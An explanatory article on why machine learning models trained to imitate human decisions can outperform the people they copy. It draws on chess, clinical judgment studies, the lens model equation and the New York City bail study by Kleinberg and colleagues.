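# Machine learning models trained on human decisions that outperform the humans

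## What does it mean for a model of people's decisions to beat the people?

An imitation model is a machine learning model that learns to predict people's decisions, such as which move a chess player will make, whether a judge will jail a defendant, or what label a doctor will put on a scan. It is trained on the decisions and the facts behind them, but not on which decisions turned out well. Psychologists reported in 1970 that a statistical model of a clinician often diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician did, although one would expect such a model to be at best as good as its demonstrators, the people who supplied the data. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in chess, bail courts, medicine, hiring and language models.

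In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on chess games from the free server Lichess, using only games of players below a certain rating. The network learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, with no access to the board or the rules. The records included each game's result, but the training used no player ratings and no reward for winning. When the players' ratings were capped at 1000, the network played at a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to take more than nine points in ten. A network trained with a cap of 1300 also reached about 1500, but one trained with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its players.

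Training penalises the network for every departure from what people played, so a perfect copy of weak players should blunder as often as they do. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a model cannot score higher than its best demonstrator if it exactly reproduces the mix of its demonstrators' choices and samples from that mix. They saw stronger play only when they lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its likeliest answer more often. The weak players' games therefore contained enough information for the network to play better than any of them, and changing how it picked its moves was enough to make use of that information.

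### Facts, decisions, outcomes and right answers

"Better" is harder to define for decisions that, unlike chess games, don't produce a winner. Bail is a useful example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* because the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

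Suppose the police arrest a 24-year-old man for shoplifting, and he has two earlier arrests and one missed court date. The entries in his file are the recorded facts. The judge reads the file, looks at the man and orders jail, which is the decision. The outcome is whether he would have come to court if released. The reference standard is the answer a researcher treats as correct when scoring judges and models. It may be the outcome, so that releasing a man who then misses court counts as a mistake. A researcher could instead ask a panel of senior judges to review the file, but then the reference standard is another human opinion.

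An imitation model learns to predict the decision from the recorded facts, while an outcome-trained model uses the same facts to predict what happened afterwards. For the man in the example, an imitation model might give a 70 per cent chance that a judge would jail him, and an outcome-trained model a 15 per cent chance that he would miss court. Defendants can be ranked by either number. An imitation model that ranks defendants by how likely a bail judge is to jail them is called a "predicted judge". A teaching chapter called *Models* draws the same contrast with loans. A lender can fit a model to whether past borrowers defaulted, or to what loan assessors predicted about them. Fitting to the assessors' predictions builds their errors into the training data, but this can still work well.

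The two kinds of model also differ in what data they can use. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that only released defendants have an outcome, although every defendant has a decision. The man in the example is in jail, so nobody learns whether he would have turned up. This problem, called selective labels, leaves gaps in an outcome-trained model's training data. An imitation model's training data has no such gaps, but anyone scoring the model against outcomes still lacks them for jailed defendants.

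### What the model keeps and what it drops

A judge may decide the same file differently on different days, and two judges may disagree about it. Noise is the part of this variation that carries no information about the right answer. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, attributed it to boredom, fatigue, illness and other distractions of working life, and argued that such error can only make a clinician less accurate.

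Shared error is a mistake that most demonstrators make in the same direction. Suppose most judges wrongly took a shoplifting charge as a sign that a defendant would flee. Averaging a thousand judges would not remove the mistake, and a model of their decisions would repeat it. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that if judges share misconceptions, a simulation of the judges will reproduce them.

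The residual is the part of a person's decision that the imitation model cannot predict from the recorded facts. Besides noise, it may include private information, meaning valid facts that the person sees but the data do not record. For example, the man's employer may have come to court and vouched for him. The residual may also include sound reasoning too intricate for the model to capture. A model that discards the residual improves on the person only if the noise did more harm than the private information and sound reasoning did good.

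These are hard to distinguish using the records alone. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024), which reanalysed the New York City bail data of Kleinberg and colleagues, starts by assuming that a judge predicts missed court dates accurately, using the recorded facts and some further information that only the judge has. It finds a systematic mistake only where the judge's decisions cannot be reconciled with that assumption, so disagreement with a model is not enough.

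### From linear formulas to neural networks

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea of modelling a judge to Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who in 1923 suggested using linear models to work out how corn judges made their decisions. Goldberg tested such models on 861 psychiatric patients, each with 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient's scores from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that person's ratings, then compared both the psychologist and the weighted sum with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it modelled in 25 of 29 cases. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were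 still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons. Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping (it is unrelated to statistical resampling). Dawes found the same pattern in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings had a correlation of .19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, and a model of the committee had a correlation of .25, although only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings he could use. He also found evidence against the explanation that the formula works by capturing the judge's expertise. Weights that he drew at random, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against, reached .39 on average, and equal weights reached .48. Across five data sets, random weights did about as well as models of the judges. This evidence suggests that the people contributed knowledge of which facts mattered and in which direction,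 and that a good part of the gain came from adding those facts up the same way every time.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies and found that the models were more accurate than the judges overall, though results varied between studies. The models' correlation with the truth was .17 higher than the judges' in a study where students forecast other students' grades, but .19 lower in one where students guessed people's IQ from inkblot tests. Later models are much larger and more flexible. Goldberg needed 11 weights per psychologist, whereas the chess network of Zhang and colleagues has 50 million parameters and was trained on games from an archive of about a billion. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes the Maia chess programs, which use a separate neural network for each band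 of player ratings to predict the next human move. A weighted sum of 11 scores can't represent a psychologist's occasional lapses, so fitting one automatically removes much of the noise. A large network can represent how often players blunder in a given position, and it will blunder at that rate unless somebody takes a further step, such as lowering the sampling temperature.

### Four standards of "better"

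A claim that a model beats people can be modest or very strong, depending on which people it is compared with and how their answers are combined. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) separates four grades of superhuman performance. In the definitions, *a* is the right answer to a question, *c* is the computer's answer, *hᵢ* is person *i*'s answer, and *h̄* is the average of everyone's answers. E is the average over all the questions, and the size of an error is its square.

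| Grade | The model does at least as well as | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average person | E[(a − c)²] ≤ the average over people of E[(a − hᵢ)²] |
| Medium | the average of everyone's answers | E[(a − c)²] ≤ E[(a − h̄)²] |
| Strong | the best person | E[(a − c)²] ≤ the smallest E[(a − hᵢ)²] of any person |
| Super-strong | the best answer anyone gives to each question | E[(a − c)²] ≤ E[the smallest (a − hᵢ)² on that question] |

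An invented example shows how far apart these standards can be. Two defendants have a true risk of missing court of 20 and 50 per cent. Judge A puts the risks at 20 and 62, judge B at 32 and 50, and judge C at 14 and 44. Their mean squared errors are 72, 72 and 36, so the average judge's error is 60 and the best judge's is 36. The judges' averaged answers, 22 and 52, are each off by two points, which gives an error of 4. Taking the best answer to each question gives an error of 0, because A was exactly right about the first defendant and B about the second. A model that reproduced the averaged answers would therefore beat every judge but still miss the super-strong grade.

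The best person can beat the group's average. If two judges overstated every risk by 12 points and the third was always right, the average would be 8 points too high, and the third judge would beat it. Cunningham therefore notes that nobody can say in general whether the medium or the strong grade is harder to reach. The answer depends on how much of the error people share.

Goldberg's data are unusually well suited to this comparison because all 29 psychologists rated all 861 patients. When accuracy is measured by correlation with the true diagnoses instead of squared error, the typical psychologist scored .28 and the typical model .31, which meets the weak standard. The average of all 29 ratings scored .35, higher than both the typical model and a model of those averaged ratings, which scored .33. The best psychologist scored .39. One model scored .43, but it was a model of the psychologist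 who ranked third, and Goldberg conceded that he had no reliable way to identify the best judge to model without the true diagnoses. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves scored .46. Modelling a single clinician therefore improved accuracy slightly, but less than averaging the ratings of all 29 did.

Most records of real decisions allow only the weak test. One judge decides each bail case, so nobody knows what the other judges would have decided, and the model can't be compared with their average or best answer. Medical studies in which several doctors read the same scan can apply stricter tests. In chess, a rating sums up each player's strength over many games, so a program can be compared with the best player it learned from. The programs that learned from players rated below 1000 and below 1300 passed this test. Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" only when a model's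 average reward exceeds that of its best demonstrator.

The super-strong standard requires a model to beat the best human answer to every question. Cunningham argues that an imitation model can meet the other three standards by cutting noise and pooling different people's expertise, but that to meet this one it would have to fill gaps between what different people know, start from better assumptions than theirs, or use knowledge that they have but cannot put into words. As of October 2023, he had not found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no person could. Zhang and colleagues say their chess programs show that a model can avoid its demonstrators' errors, but are not evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

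## Why can a copy be more accurate than the person copied?

Suppose a defendant's true chance of missing court is 20 per cent, and a large group of judges estimate it. Their estimates average 23 per cent, so they share an error of 3 points, and they scatter around 23 with a standard deviation of 4. Write one judge's error as *b* + *e*, where *b* is the shared error and *e* is that judge's own departure from the group's average. The squared error is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Averaging over all the judges removes the middle term, because the departures sum to zero, and leaves

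mean squared error = *b*² + variance = 3² + 4² = 25.

The square root of 25 is 5, so a typical judge is off by about 5 points. Somebody who always answered 23 would be off by 3.

Training on these estimates pushes an imitation model towards 23, although nobody supplies the true figure. When the answers are numbers, the usual training penalty is the squared difference between the model's output and the person's answer. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026), a paper on robots that learn from human demonstrations, splits this penalty into two parts. One is the squared distance between the output and people's average answer to the same facts. The other is the variance of people's answers around that average, which the paper calls the noise floor because training cannot lower it. For the defendant in the example, a model that outputs *m* has an average penalty of (*m* − 23)²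 + 16, which is smallest when *m* is 23.

Even then, the model's estimates differ from a randomly chosen judge's by about 4 points and from the true risk by 3. It estimates the risk better than the judges do, even though it predicts any particular judge's estimate only moderately well. How closely it matches the judges is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

With few judges, some of the scatter remains. The average of *n* independent estimates has a mean squared error of 9 + 16/*n*, which gives an error of 3.6 points for four judges and 3.03 for a hundred. More estimates would bring the error closer to 3 but never below it.

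### When the discarded part is worth something

The calculation so far treats the scatter as pure noise. But a judge who goes above the average for one defendant and below it for another may be reacting to something that the file leaves out. To allow for this, take one judge, follow that judge across many cases, and measure accuracy by correlation with the truth, as most of the psychological studies do. (Correlation ignores constant shifts, so a judge who overstated every risk by exactly 3 points would lose nothing on this measure.)

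Put the judge's estimates on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call them *J*. They split into two parts:

*J* = *R*·*P* + √(1 − *R*²)·*U*

Here *P* is the predictable part, the imitation model's output, and *U* is the residual, both also on the standard scale. *R* is the correlation between the judge's estimates and *P*. For a linear formula fitted by least squares, *P* and *U* are uncorrelated, because any correlation would mean a better fit was available.

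Now let *p* be the correlation of the predictable part with the truth, and *u* the correlation of the residual with the truth. The model's accuracy is simply *p*. The judge's accuracy is *R*·*p* + √(1 − *R*²)·*u*. The model is more accurate when

*p*(1 − *R*) > √(1 − *R*²)·*u*,

and since 1 − *R*² equals (1 − *R*)(1 + *R*), this simplifies to

*u* < *p*·√((1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*)).

Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the judge's decisions (*R*) and 0.5 with the truth (*p*). The judge's residual is the part of those decisions that the model doesn't capture. If the residual is pure noise, the judge's accuracy is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the model. If the residual has a correlation of 0.167 with the truth, the two are equally accurate. At 0.3, the judge's accuracy is 0.58 and the model is a poor replacement.

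The threshold depends on how predictable the judge is. These figures keep *p* at 0.5:

| *R* | Judge's accuracy if the residual is pure noise | Model's gain in that case | Residual correlation at which judge and model tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.08 |

Replacing a very consistent judge with a model of that judge can improve accuracy only a little. If the part of the judgments that the model doesn't capture contains even a small amount of valid knowledge, losing it is enough to cancel the improvement.

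A model can also outperform a judge who knows something the model doesn't. With *R* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1, the judge scores 0.46 and the model 0.50. The best possible weighting of the two parts would score 0.51, so the residual contained useful information, but the judge gave it far too much weight. A model's higher score therefore doesn't prove that the judge's departures from it were worthless, which has to be tested separately.

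### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a standard version of this algebra, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's lens model of judgment. Brunswik treated both a person's judgment and the truth as functions of the same observable facts, or "cues". An analyst fits one linear formula that predicts the judgment from the cues and another that predicts the truth from them. The lens model equation then gives the person's accuracy, *rₐ*, in the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*:

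*rₐ* = *G*·*Rₑ*·*Rₛ* + *C*·√(1 − *Rₛ*²)·√(1 − *Rₑ*²)

*Rₛ* is the *R* of the previous calculation, the correlation between the person's judgments and the formula for that person. *Rₑ* is the correlation between the truth and the best linear formula for it, so it measures how predictable the task is. *G* is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas, and it is high when the person weights the facts roughly as the best formula does. *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, a doctor's unexplained pessimism about certain patients tends to go with unexplained deaths.

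The accuracy of the formula for the person is *G*·*Rₑ*, which corresponds to *p*, while *C*·√(1 − *Rₑ*²) corresponds to *u*. Subtracting the person's accuracy from the formula's gives the gain from replacing the person:

gain = *G*·*Rₑ*·(1 − *Rₛ*) − *C*·√(1 − *Rₛ*²)·√(1 − *Rₑ*²)

The gain is large when the facts predict the truth well and the judge weights them sensibly but inconsistently. It shrinks as *C* rises. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined such conditions with results from earlier studies and concluded that models of judges improve judgment "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". He inferred that an organisation with no good record of outcomes can use judgmental bootstrapping blindly and still be confident of an improvement. This is the method's main attraction, since an organisation with good records could fit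 a formula to the outcomes directly. However, without outcomes the organisation can't measure *C* either, so its confidence depends on assuming that its own judges resemble those psychologists have studied.

### One person's lapses and many people's differences

A model trained on many judges can remove more error than a model of one judge. In the opening example the judges' estimates had a variance of 16. Suppose that 9 of this comes from lapses that vary from day to day, and 7 from lasting differences between judges, such as one judge's habit of treating young defendants as riskier than colleagues do. Adding 9, the square of the error all the judges share, gives a single judge a mean squared error of 25, or an error of 5 points. A model of that judge removes the lapses but keeps the habits, which leaves 16, or an error of 4 points. A model trained on all the judges also averages out the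 habits, which leaves only the shared error of 3 points.

Goldberg found that the average judgment of all 29 psychologists was more accurate than the typical model of a single psychologist. A formula fitted to that average was slightly less accurate than the average itself, probably because averaging had already removed most of the noise and the formula left out some valid judgment.

Pooling can also combine specialists' knowledge. Cunningham gives the example of an image model that learns to recognise tumours from several radiologists, each of whom labels only the scans in their own field. The model could outperform any single radiologist across all the scans, even if each radiologist were perfectly consistent. This gain depends on each case going to someone who understands it.

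Adding people helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose that, apart from the constant 3 points, each judge's error has a standard deviation of 4, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of .25, perhaps because they had the same training or read the same misleading entry in the file. The average of *n* judges then has an error variance of 16 × (.25 + .75/*n*). Its standard deviation is 2.6 points with four judges and 2.0 with a hundred, and adding more barely reduces it further. If the errors were independent, a hundred judges would bring it down to 0.4. Shared errors that vary from case to case, including those caused by a common prejudice, will be reproduced by a model trained on the group if they follow from the recorded facts.

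Averaging has another weakness, which research on forecasting brings out. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, use a "bias-information-noise" model of how people put probabilities on events. Each event depends on a hidden total of signals for and against it, and happens if the total is above zero. A forecaster forms a personal total from a sample of signals, some of which are irrelevant. The model then defines its three components as follows:

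- Bias is the forecaster's average total minus the true average total.
- Information is the covariance between the forecaster's total and the true one.
- Noise is the variance of the forecaster's total minus that covariance.

The split is useful because a forecaster with no bias and no noise can still be inaccurate because they know too little. The earlier decomposition instead includes ignorance common to everyone in the shared error.

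Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers answered questions in forecasting tournaments sponsored over four years by a US intelligence research agency. One question, from September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Simple averaging improved on individual forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods of combining forecasts also reduced bias and extracted more information from the crowd.

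Averaging forecasts can understate the combined evidence behind them. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies raising the probability to 70 per cent. Their average is 70 per cent, but somebody who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the three odds of 7 to 3 together and arrive at about 93 per cent. Averaging treats the forecasts as repeated measurements of one quantity, although each reflects different evidence. An imitation model that learns to output the average forecast has the same limitation.

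### How often models of judges win, and by how much

Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers from 1954 to 2006 that reported enough data to fill in the lens model equation. The papers covered 259 judgment tasks, with an average of 19 people per task making 88 judgments each. (*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 249 tasks.) The judges' accuracy, measured as a correlation, averaged .55, and that of their models averaged .64. If the scores follow bell curves, a judge with average accuracy puts two randomly chosen cases in the right order about 69 per cent of the time and a model with average accuracy about 72 per cent, which is a slight improvement.

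The models had the higher average in every group of tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth separated out, but the size of the gain varied a good deal:

| Group (number of tasks) | Judges' accuracy | Models' gain | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (200) | .56 | .11 | .03 |
| People with some training (29) | .59 | .05 | .09 |
| Experts (27) | .49 | .01 | .17 |
| Experimenter supplies the cues (211) | .55 | .10 | .03 |
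| Judge must work out the cues (40) | .60 | .05 | .13 |
| Laboratory studies (208) | .56 | .10 | .04 |
| Field studies (48) | .52 | .06 | .09 |

The gain is smaller where *C* is larger, as the equation implies. In a typical task with the average values for all tasks, *C* would have to reach about .35 for the judge to match the model, but its actual average was .05. The same calculation for experts gives a threshold of about .23, against an average of .17, so an expert needs only a little more valid knowledge than usual to beat the model. The gain is larger when the judge is less consistent. In Karelaia and Hogarth's regression, a judge whose *Rₛ* was .1 lower stood to gain about .06 more from being replaced, with the other measured features of the task held constant.

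The overall average probably makes the models look better than they are. About four in five of the tasks came from laboratories, where the experimenter usually gave people only two or three numbers, so they had no private information to use. Many of those papers did not report *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero. They also calculated the models' accuracy from the equation, though they acknowledge that only a test on new cases can establish it.

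Kaufmann and Wittmann chose their 35 studies more strictly, keeping only tasks that resembled real decisions and gave people no feedback. Across 52 tasks, the models' correlation with the truth was .07 higher on average than the people's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .01 to .13. Karelaia and Hogarth also found a gain of .07 in the 67 tasks that offered no chance to learn, but the two collections share many studies.

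It is less clear how often the models outperformed the people. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that 42 of the 52 tasks favoured the model, but the gains printed in their tables are above zero for 35 tasks, zero for six and below zero for 11. The median printed gain is .04. The two largest, .73 and .67, come from one study in which eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale. Without those two gains, the average would drop to about .06. Four of the six zeros come from one study of temperature and rainfall forecasts. The equation gives zero when forecasters apply their rules almost perfectly and have no useful residual. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed 11 earlier comparisons, and by Kaufmann and Wittmann's count the models did better in eight, worse in one and equally well in two.

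It remains unclear whether experts benefit. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's main analysis, the gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, with a confidence interval for experts of −.07 to .10. When they corrected for measurement error and similar distortions, the overall gain rose to .23, and experts gained more than novices (.22 versus .17). They prefer the corrected figures but note that these come from a smaller set of tasks. Only one of their studies, the weather study, compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and it included just two experts and two novices.

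### Too little data, or too simple a formula

A formula fitted to a person's judgments keeps some of the noise it was meant to remove. If it has *d* weights and is fitted to *n* judgments, it keeps roughly *d*/*n* of the person's noise variance, as long as *d* is much smaller than *n*. Goldberg's 11-weight formulas kept about 1 per cent of the noise variance when he fitted them to all his patients, and about 13 per cent when he fitted them to a tenth of the patients. This helps explain why the formulas beat the psychologists they copied less often in the second test, though that test also used new patients.

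The quality of the demonstrations matters as well as their number. Kulkarni and colleagues ranked robot demonstrations by how smoothly the human operator had moved, on the theory that jerky movement indicates poor control. On one simulated task, a robot trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations had a 16 per cent higher success rate than one trained on all of them. Discarding demonstrations raises *d*/*n*, but it can still improve the copy if the discarded ones were noisy enough. The gain may be larger for robots than for one-off judgments, because an early slip puts the robot in a position where later slips are more likely.

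Averaging people's decisions works poorly when there are two good ways to solve a problem. If half the operators steer a robot arm to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the average path runs straight into it. A model can avoid this by choosing the most common action, as a chess program can do with moves.

A formula can also be too simple to capture the judgment of the person it copies. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately and dangerous together, and each patient has a 50% chance of taking each one, independently of the other. A doctor who flags exactly the patients taking both drugs is always right. The best weighted sum of the two facts has a correlation of .82 with her answers, and therefore with the truth, so replacing her with the formula would lower accuracy from 1 to .82. Yet her *Rₛ* of .82 is almost the same as that of the unsteady judge in the earlier example, whose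 *R* was .8. Karelaia and Hogarth call *Rₛ* "response consistency" in their text and "response linearity" in their diagram, and it reflects both. They suggest that experts' higher *C* may come from nonlinear reasoning like this.

With two drugs, one extra weight for taking both would make the formula perfect. Correcting the formula gets harder as the number of facts grows. In one study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, doctors judged the circulation of intensive-care patients from 32 facts. These facts form 496 possible pairs, but the study had only 440 judgments, so an analyst would have to leave out most of the combinations or risk fitting noise. Asking the doctors to judge some patients twice would at least show how much a better formula could improve on the simple one, because a doctor with a complicated but steady rule gives the same answer both times, whereas lapses produce different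 answers.

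## Does a model of the judge beat the judge in bail cases?

Kleinberg and colleagues found that a model of New York City's bail judges ranked defendants for jail better than the judges did, measured by how many people then missed court. Bail judges look like a difficult test for an imitation model. They are professionals, and in the lens-model studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, replacing experts with models of themselves raised the correlation with the truth by just .01. Bail judges also see the defendant in person, whereas the model has only the file.

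### The records and the two models

The data cover all arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013, about 1.46 million cases. Many never reached a bail decision, for example because the police issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. Excluding these left 758,027 cases. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside 203,338 of them for a final check and randomly divided the remaining 554,689, using four-fifths to train their models and one-fifth to test them.

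Judges released 73.6 per cent of the defendants in this working sample, and 15.2 per cent of those released failed to appear in court. New York, unlike most states, asked judges to consider only this risk, not the risk of a new offence. The paper therefore trains its main model on failure to appear, which it misleadingly calls "crime" for short. The figures below refer to missed court dates unless otherwise noted.

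The models receive about fifty recorded variables, which describe the most serious current charge, earlier arrests and convictions, earlier missed court dates, and the defendant's age, the only demographic fact included. The judges also knew all the charges and saw how the defendant dressed and behaved. The models were compared with judges who already had a simple statistical aid, a release recommendation from a six-item checklist that asks, for instance, whether the defendant has a local address and expects anyone to come to court in support.

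Kleinberg and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts defendants into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has missed court before, and assigns the same risk to everyone in a group. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the model gives a defendant a risk *m* of missing court, the training penalty is −log(*m*) when the defendant misses court and −log(1 − *m*) when the defendant appears. For a predicted risk of 20 per cent, the penalty is 0.22 if the defendant appears and 1.61 if not. To choose the size and number of the trees, the researchers repeatedly fitted the model to four-fifths of the training data and checked it on the remaining fifth.

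The outcome-trained model learned from released defendants only. The predicted judge used the same recorded facts but learned the judges' decisions instead.

### Selective labels

The outcome-trained model performed reasonably well on released defendants in the test data. Given one who missed court and one who appeared, it assigned the higher risk to the one who missed court about 71 per cent of the time. This doesn't show whether the model would improve on the judges' decisions, because that also depends on how good those decisions already are. A weak model would help if judges jailed people at random, but even a very accurate one could add nothing if they already ranked defendants perfectly.

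We can't directly compare a model with judges by letting it decide every case and counting the missed court dates, because there are no outcomes for defendants whom the model would release but the judges jailed. Released defendants with similar files may be a poor guide to how they would behave, since the judges may have had a good reason for jailing them that the file omits. Kleinberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which judges know that a certain gang tattoo signals high risk and never release a young defendant who has one. The young defendants with known outcomes then all lack the tattoo, so applying their rate of missed court dates to the jailed ones would badly underestimate the risk of releasing them.

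The outcome is unknown only when a model releases someone whom the judge jailed. If the model instead jails someone whom the judge released, the records show whether that person missed court, and jail would have prevented it. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison in which the model only adds people to those the judge jailed.

Differences between judges made this possible. Defendants who come before different judges in the same courthouse, on the same weekday of the same month, look alike on average, although neither judges nor defendants are formally assigned by lottery. The study found 577 combinations of courthouse, month and weekday with at least five judges, covering 313,601 cases. To check whether riskier defendants tended to go to certain judges, the researchers compared the risk implied by defendants' files across lenient and strict judges, then shuffled the leniency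 labels a thousand times within each combination. The real differences were about as large as chance would produce.

They then split the cases into fifths by how lenient the judge was. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants, or 829 in every 1,000, and the second fifth released 6.6 points fewer, or about 763. The comparison starts with the lenient judges' 829 releases, whose outcomes are all known, and hypothetically jails 66 of those people in the order that a model gives. This leaves 763 releases, as many as the second fifth of judges made from a similar group of defendants. The set with fewer missed court dates reflects the better choice of whom to jail.

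### What the predicted judge achieved

The second most lenient fifth of judges had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth. When Kleinberg and colleagues instead used a model of judges' decisions to choose the same number of extra people to jail, starting with those whom judges were predicted to be most likely to jail, the reduction was 13.4 per cent. Using the model trained on outcomes to choose them gave a reduction of 20.1 per cent.

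Jailing more defendants prevents some missed court dates whoever is chosen, because a person in jail cannot miss one. The table therefore adds a column for jailing the extra people at random, calculated from the release rates. For example, jailing 66 of 829 released defendants at random would prevent, on average, 66/829 or 8.0 per cent of the missed dates.

| Judges, by leniency | Extra detention (points) | Reduction if the extra people were random | Reduction by the judges | Reduction by the predicted judge | Reduction by the outcome-trained model |
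|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 8.0% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 11.6% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 16.3% | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 26.9% | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

Seen this way, the stricter judges picked their additional detainees only a little better than chance. The second fifth of judges could have drawn all of their extra detainees from the 12 per cent of defendants to whom the outcome-trained model assigned the highest risk, but only a third came from that group. The rest came from throughout the range of predicted risk, including low-risk defendants.

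To match the second fifth's reduction in missed court dates, the predicted judge needed 4.7 points of extra detention, compared with 6.6 for the judges and 2.8 for the outcome-trained model. It therefore reduced the extra detention by half as much as the outcome-trained model did. Kleinberg and colleagues say the predicted judge gets "roughly halfway" to the gain from ranking by predicted risk. That is fair for detention, where it achieved between 43 and 52 per cent of the gain in the four comparisons. For missed court dates at equal detention, it achieved less, between 34 and 48 per cent.

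All four comparisons show a gain, but they are not independent, because each starts from the releases made by the same lenient judges. The paper also gives no standard errors for the comparisons, so it is hard to tell how precise the estimates of the gain are.

The test was also harder for the predicted judge because a lenient judge had already chosen to release every additional defendant it could jail. Those at the top of its list were people whom most judges would have been inclined to jail, so the lenient judges may have had good private reasons for making exceptions. If they did, jailing these people should have prevented few missed court dates, but it prevented more than the stricter judges' own choices did.

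Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges' responses to facts outside the file, such as a defendant's demeanour, make their decisions worse on average. Those facts may still be useful, since judges may only have given them too much weight. The records also can't show whether a judge overreacted to a defendant's manner or was tired.

Some of the variation may not come from the judges. In many cases the judge sets a sum of money, and the defendant goes to jail only if nobody pays it. The study treats this as a single decision to release or jail. Of two defendants with identical files and the same bail, one may be released and the other jailed because only one has a relative with savings. The predicted judge averages over such differences too, and the calculation then counts them as part of the judges' error. Kleinberg and colleagues looked separately at people released without having to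 pay, and found that the riskiest 1 per cent of them missed court at a rate of 59 per cent, about the same as the riskiest 1 per cent of all released defendants. This shows that judges release high-risk people even when money plays no part, but not how much of the predicted judge's advantage comes from averaging out defendants' ability to pay.

### One judge or a crowd?

The predicted judge learned from many judges, so it may owe its success to pooling them and not to removing any one judge's lapses.

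Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on individual judges' caseloads, using only judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and report results for seven of them. They used each model to choose extra people to jail from among those the lenient judges had released. Each model did better than the stricter judges' actual decisions, so the effect does not require pooling cases from many judges.

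However, the check compares a model of one judge with groups of other judges, not with the judge it copies. The seven judges had the largest caseloads, and if they were also better than their colleagues, a model of any of them could beat the groups without beating the judge it copies. Goldberg could compare clinicians with their own models, but the missing outcomes make that comparison much harder for bail judges. The evidence that a model of New York's judges outperforms them as a group is stronger than the evidence that a model of each judge would outperform that judge.

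### The full simulation and the published version

The study's best-known figures are for the outcome-trained model, in a more ambitious simulation where it re-ranks all defendants and may release people whom judges jailed. Under the judges, 11.3 per cent of all defendants were released and then missed court. With the same number of releases, the model would cut this by about a quarter, to 8.5 per cent. If it instead kept the number of missed court dates the same, it would cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to about 15.3 per cent. The model outperformed each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads. A logistic regression also improved on the judges, but the gain from boosted trees was 25 per cent larger.

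The predicted-judge results and other details here come from the 2017 working paper. Its abstract gives possible reductions of 24.8 per cent in "crime" and 42.0 per cent in the jail population. The version Kleinberg and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018 gives 24.7 and 41.9 per cent. The working paper's tables give 24.68 and 41.85, so the difference appears to be rounding. The abstracts also differ in emphasis, which is more relevant to imitation models. The 2017 abstract names judges' tendency to treat noise as signal as a key problem, based on the model that predicts their decisions. The 2018 abstract omits this and covers only the gains from predicting defendants' behaviour. The omission makes the predicted judge less prominent in the published argument, though it is not a retraction.

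Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated the analysis on a Department of Justice sample of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban US counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these counties asked judges to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so the outcome was a missed court date or a new arrest. The outcome-trained model could reduce this combined rate by 18.8 per cent while releasing the same number of people, or jail 24.5 per cent fewer people while keeping the combined rate the same. The researchers required the model to keep each county's release rate in each year, so that it couldn't gain by jailing more people in high-risk counties.

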